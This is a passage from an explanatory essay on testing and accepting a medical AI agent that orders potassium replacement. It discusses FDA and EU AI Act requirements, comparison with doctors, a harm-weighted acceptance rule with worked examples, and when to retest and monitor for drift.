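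These accounts may differ only about what counts as a generative AI device. If a fixed protocol makes the medical decision and the language model only conducts the conversation, one observer might include UpDoc and another might not. UpDoc reportedly took the 510(k) route, which the Congressional Research Service describes as requiring a device to be "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market in its purpose, technology and test performance. That standard does not specifically require testing with paraphrases or repeated runs.

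The design matters more than the label here. With a fixed protocol, a tester can focus on whether the conversation yields the right facts. Suppose patients have to report kidney disease before an agent orders potassium. One might mention "kidney failure", another "dialysis on Tuesdays", and a third might answer only the question about tablets. The tester would check that all three conversations lead to the same entry in the form, or to a further question. The clinician would review both that entry and the final order.

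### Europe's AI Act

The European Union comes closer to requiring stability in general. Article 15 of its AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. Manufacturers must also state accuracy levels in the instructions for use. The Act, as passed in 2024, set August 2027 as the start date of these requirements for medical devices that need an outside body's approval, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a later date.

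A tester could reasonably argue that an agent does not perform consistently if its orders depend on who typed the request. This is an inference, because Article 15 mentions neither paraphrases nor repeated runs and sets no threshold. "Consistently" also refers to the level of accuracy and robustness over time, so an agent with a steady compliance rate of 80% might meet the requirement while treating identical patients differently from run to run.

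### Is it enough to match doctors?

Doctors do not always follow guidelines or agree with one another. McGlynn and colleagues (2003), in *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States*, found that patients received about 55% of recommended care. The cancer doctors in Unell and colleagues' study sometimes disagreed about the same record. One argument is therefore that patients are no worse off if an agent follows a protocol as often as doctors do, and that a higher standard would keep a useful tool from people whom busy staff now miss.

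The FDA's discussion paper is compatible with this argument. Innolitics quotes it as suggesting "a median clinician in practice" as one comparator. WSGR adds that the agency has asked whether it is sometimes fair to compare a device with the care a patient would otherwise get, such as a delayed specialist review or no care.

The 55% figure would be a poor target for the potassium agent, though. It is an old average over many conditions, and it measures the care patients received, whereas the agent is given the result and the protocol. A hospital can get a better figure from its own records by counting how often a result below 3.5 led to both orders within a few hours. Testing whether the same doctor would make the same decision twice is harder, because doctors remember cases. The testers would have to change the name and incidental details and wait several weeks before showing the case again.

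The main reply to the argument is that a fault in one agent repeats across many patients. Suppose 50 doctors each treat 20 patients with low potassium a year, for a total of 1,000. If one doctor misunderstands the protocol, 20 patients are affected. If all 50 rely on an agent that misreads it after an update, the error affects all 1,000, as well as patients at every other hospital that uses the agent. Colleagues also catch some of a doctor's mistakes because they look at the patient afresh, but they catch fewer if they consult the same agent.

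One advantage of a shared fault is that a single correction fixes it everywhere, which is faster than retraining 50 doctors. The number of patients affected therefore depends largely on how quickly the hospital notices the fault. Suppose an update makes the agent omit the potassium for 20% of patients, and a pharmacist checks one patient in ten at random. Each patient has a 2% chance of being both affected and checked, so on average the hospital would treat about 50 patients before the pharmacist found an omission. By then, two and a half weeks would have passed and about ten patients would have gone without potassium. A program that checked every patient would find the fault after about five patients, with one omission.

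Matching doctors' compliance with guidelines is thus a reasonable minimum for the agent's average compliance if the hospital can find new faults within days. It is too weak for the worst wording, because a patient whose doctor phrases requests badly gets no benefit from the agent's good average, and the hospital could have removed that risk by testing the wording beforehand.

### An acceptance rule for the potassium protocol

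The following rule is an illustration, and a hospital's own clinicians would have to set the numbers. They start by giving each kind of failure a number of harm points:

| Failure | Harm points |
|---|---|
| Correct replacement, but no repeat test | 1 |
| No replacement, or far too little | 5 |
| Dangerous order, such as potassium for a patient at 5.6 | 500 |

The harm score is the total number of points per 1,000 runs. Suppose agent P leaves out the repeat test in 30 runs and the replacement in 10. It complies in 96% of runs and scores

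30 × 1 + 10 × 5 = 80

Agent Q leaves out the repeat test in 5 runs and the replacement in 5, and places a dangerous order in 2. It complies in 98.8% of runs but scores

5 × 1 + 5 × 5 + 2 × 500 = 1,030

A hospital that chose by compliance alone would buy agent Q, which does about 13 times as much harm. These scores depend on the mix of patients. A good test includes a larger share of difficult cases than a ward does, so the hospital should weight each type of patient by how often it occurs on its wards.

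The rule then has three parts:

1. The agent must place no dangerous orders in the test, and a separate program must block them in use.
2. The average harm score must be at most 100.
3. The harm score under every tested wording must be at most 150.

The ban on dangerous orders is separate from the score so that good results elsewhere cannot offset a dangerous order. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same principle for banks. Under its scheme, an agent that fails a safety condition cannot get a reliability certificate, however well it performs on average.

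Agent Q fails at once. Agent P passes the limit on the average, but its results differ between wordings:

| Wording | No repeat test, per 1,000 runs | No replacement, per 1,000 runs | Compliance | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 99% | 18 |
| B | 16 | 4 | 98% | 36 |
| C | 24 | 6 | 97% | 54 |
| D | 72 | 28 | 90% | 212 |

Wording D exceeds the limit of 150, so the hospital should not accept agent P as it stands. Weighting the wordings by how often staff use them would not change this. If half the requests used wording A, a quarter B, a fifth C and one in twenty D, the average score would fall to 39, but patients whose doctors used wording D would still face about 12 times the harm of those whose doctors used wording A. If the hospital adds a button that always sends wording A, only that wording has to pass. If it adds a program that checks for missing orders, it can test the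 agent and the program together.

Testing alone cannot enforce the ban on dangerous orders. After 3,000 independent runs without a dangerous order, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000, which would add 500 points to the score and alone exceed the limit. Ruling out a contribution of more than 100 points would take about 15,000 runs without a dangerous order. It is much easier to write a program that recalculates the dose from the record and refuses any other dose. The program would also refuse any potassium order for a patient whose potassium is at or above 3.5 or who has severe kidney failure. The hospital should also compare the other limits with the upper end of the uncertainty interval, not with the estimate.

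If the hospital relies on doctors to approve each order, it should test the doctors' review too. Hsu and colleagues suggest examining how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. They also suggest slipping in wrong proposals, intercepted before they take effect, to see how many the reviewers catch. In the potassium case, a wrong proposal could be an order for 4 mEq. If nearly every doctor approves it within seconds, the hospital should apply the rule as though the agent were acting alone.

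### When to test again

Hsu and colleagues would attach to each test result a list of the changes that cancel it and those that call for a partial retest. For the potassium agent, the list might look like this:

| Change | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Repeat the whole test |
| New standing instructions or tools | Repeat the whole test |
| New temperature or other decoding setting | Repeat the whole test |
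| New server, graphics processor or number format | Rerun a fixed sample that includes close decisions, and the whole test if compliance falls |
| New edition of the protocol | Revise the permitted actions, then repeat the whole test |
| New layout on the doctor's screen, with the same text reaching the model | No retest of the agent, but check that doctors still notice its warnings |

D'Amario and colleagues found that running the same model on a different computer can change many of its answers while barely changing its accuracy. After a change of server, the hospital should therefore compare decisions patient by patient as well as the overall rate.

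Some changes will go unannounced. Lenz notes that under current FDA quality rules, a design change triggers new verification after release, but the performance of generative AI can drift without a design change. A weekly rerun of fixed cases can detect this drift. Suppose the rerun covers 100 different patients, and the agent normally complies for 98% of them. An alarm set at six or more failures would go off by chance in about 1.5% of weeks, or less than once a year. If compliance fell to 90%, the alarm would have a 94% chance of going off in the first week. Smaller falls would take longer to detect. The patients should include some whose requests use the weakest accepted wording.

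The hospital should decide beforehand what happens when the alarm goes off. The safest response is to suspend the agent's ability to place orders and have staff apply the protocol themselves until a full test is complete. Staff can do this only if they still know how, so a hospital that hands the potassium protocol to an agent should keep them in practice. Hsu and colleagues also raise the possibility of approval that expires after a fixed number of days unless someone renews it, which would catch changes that the supplier's notices and the weekly check had missed.
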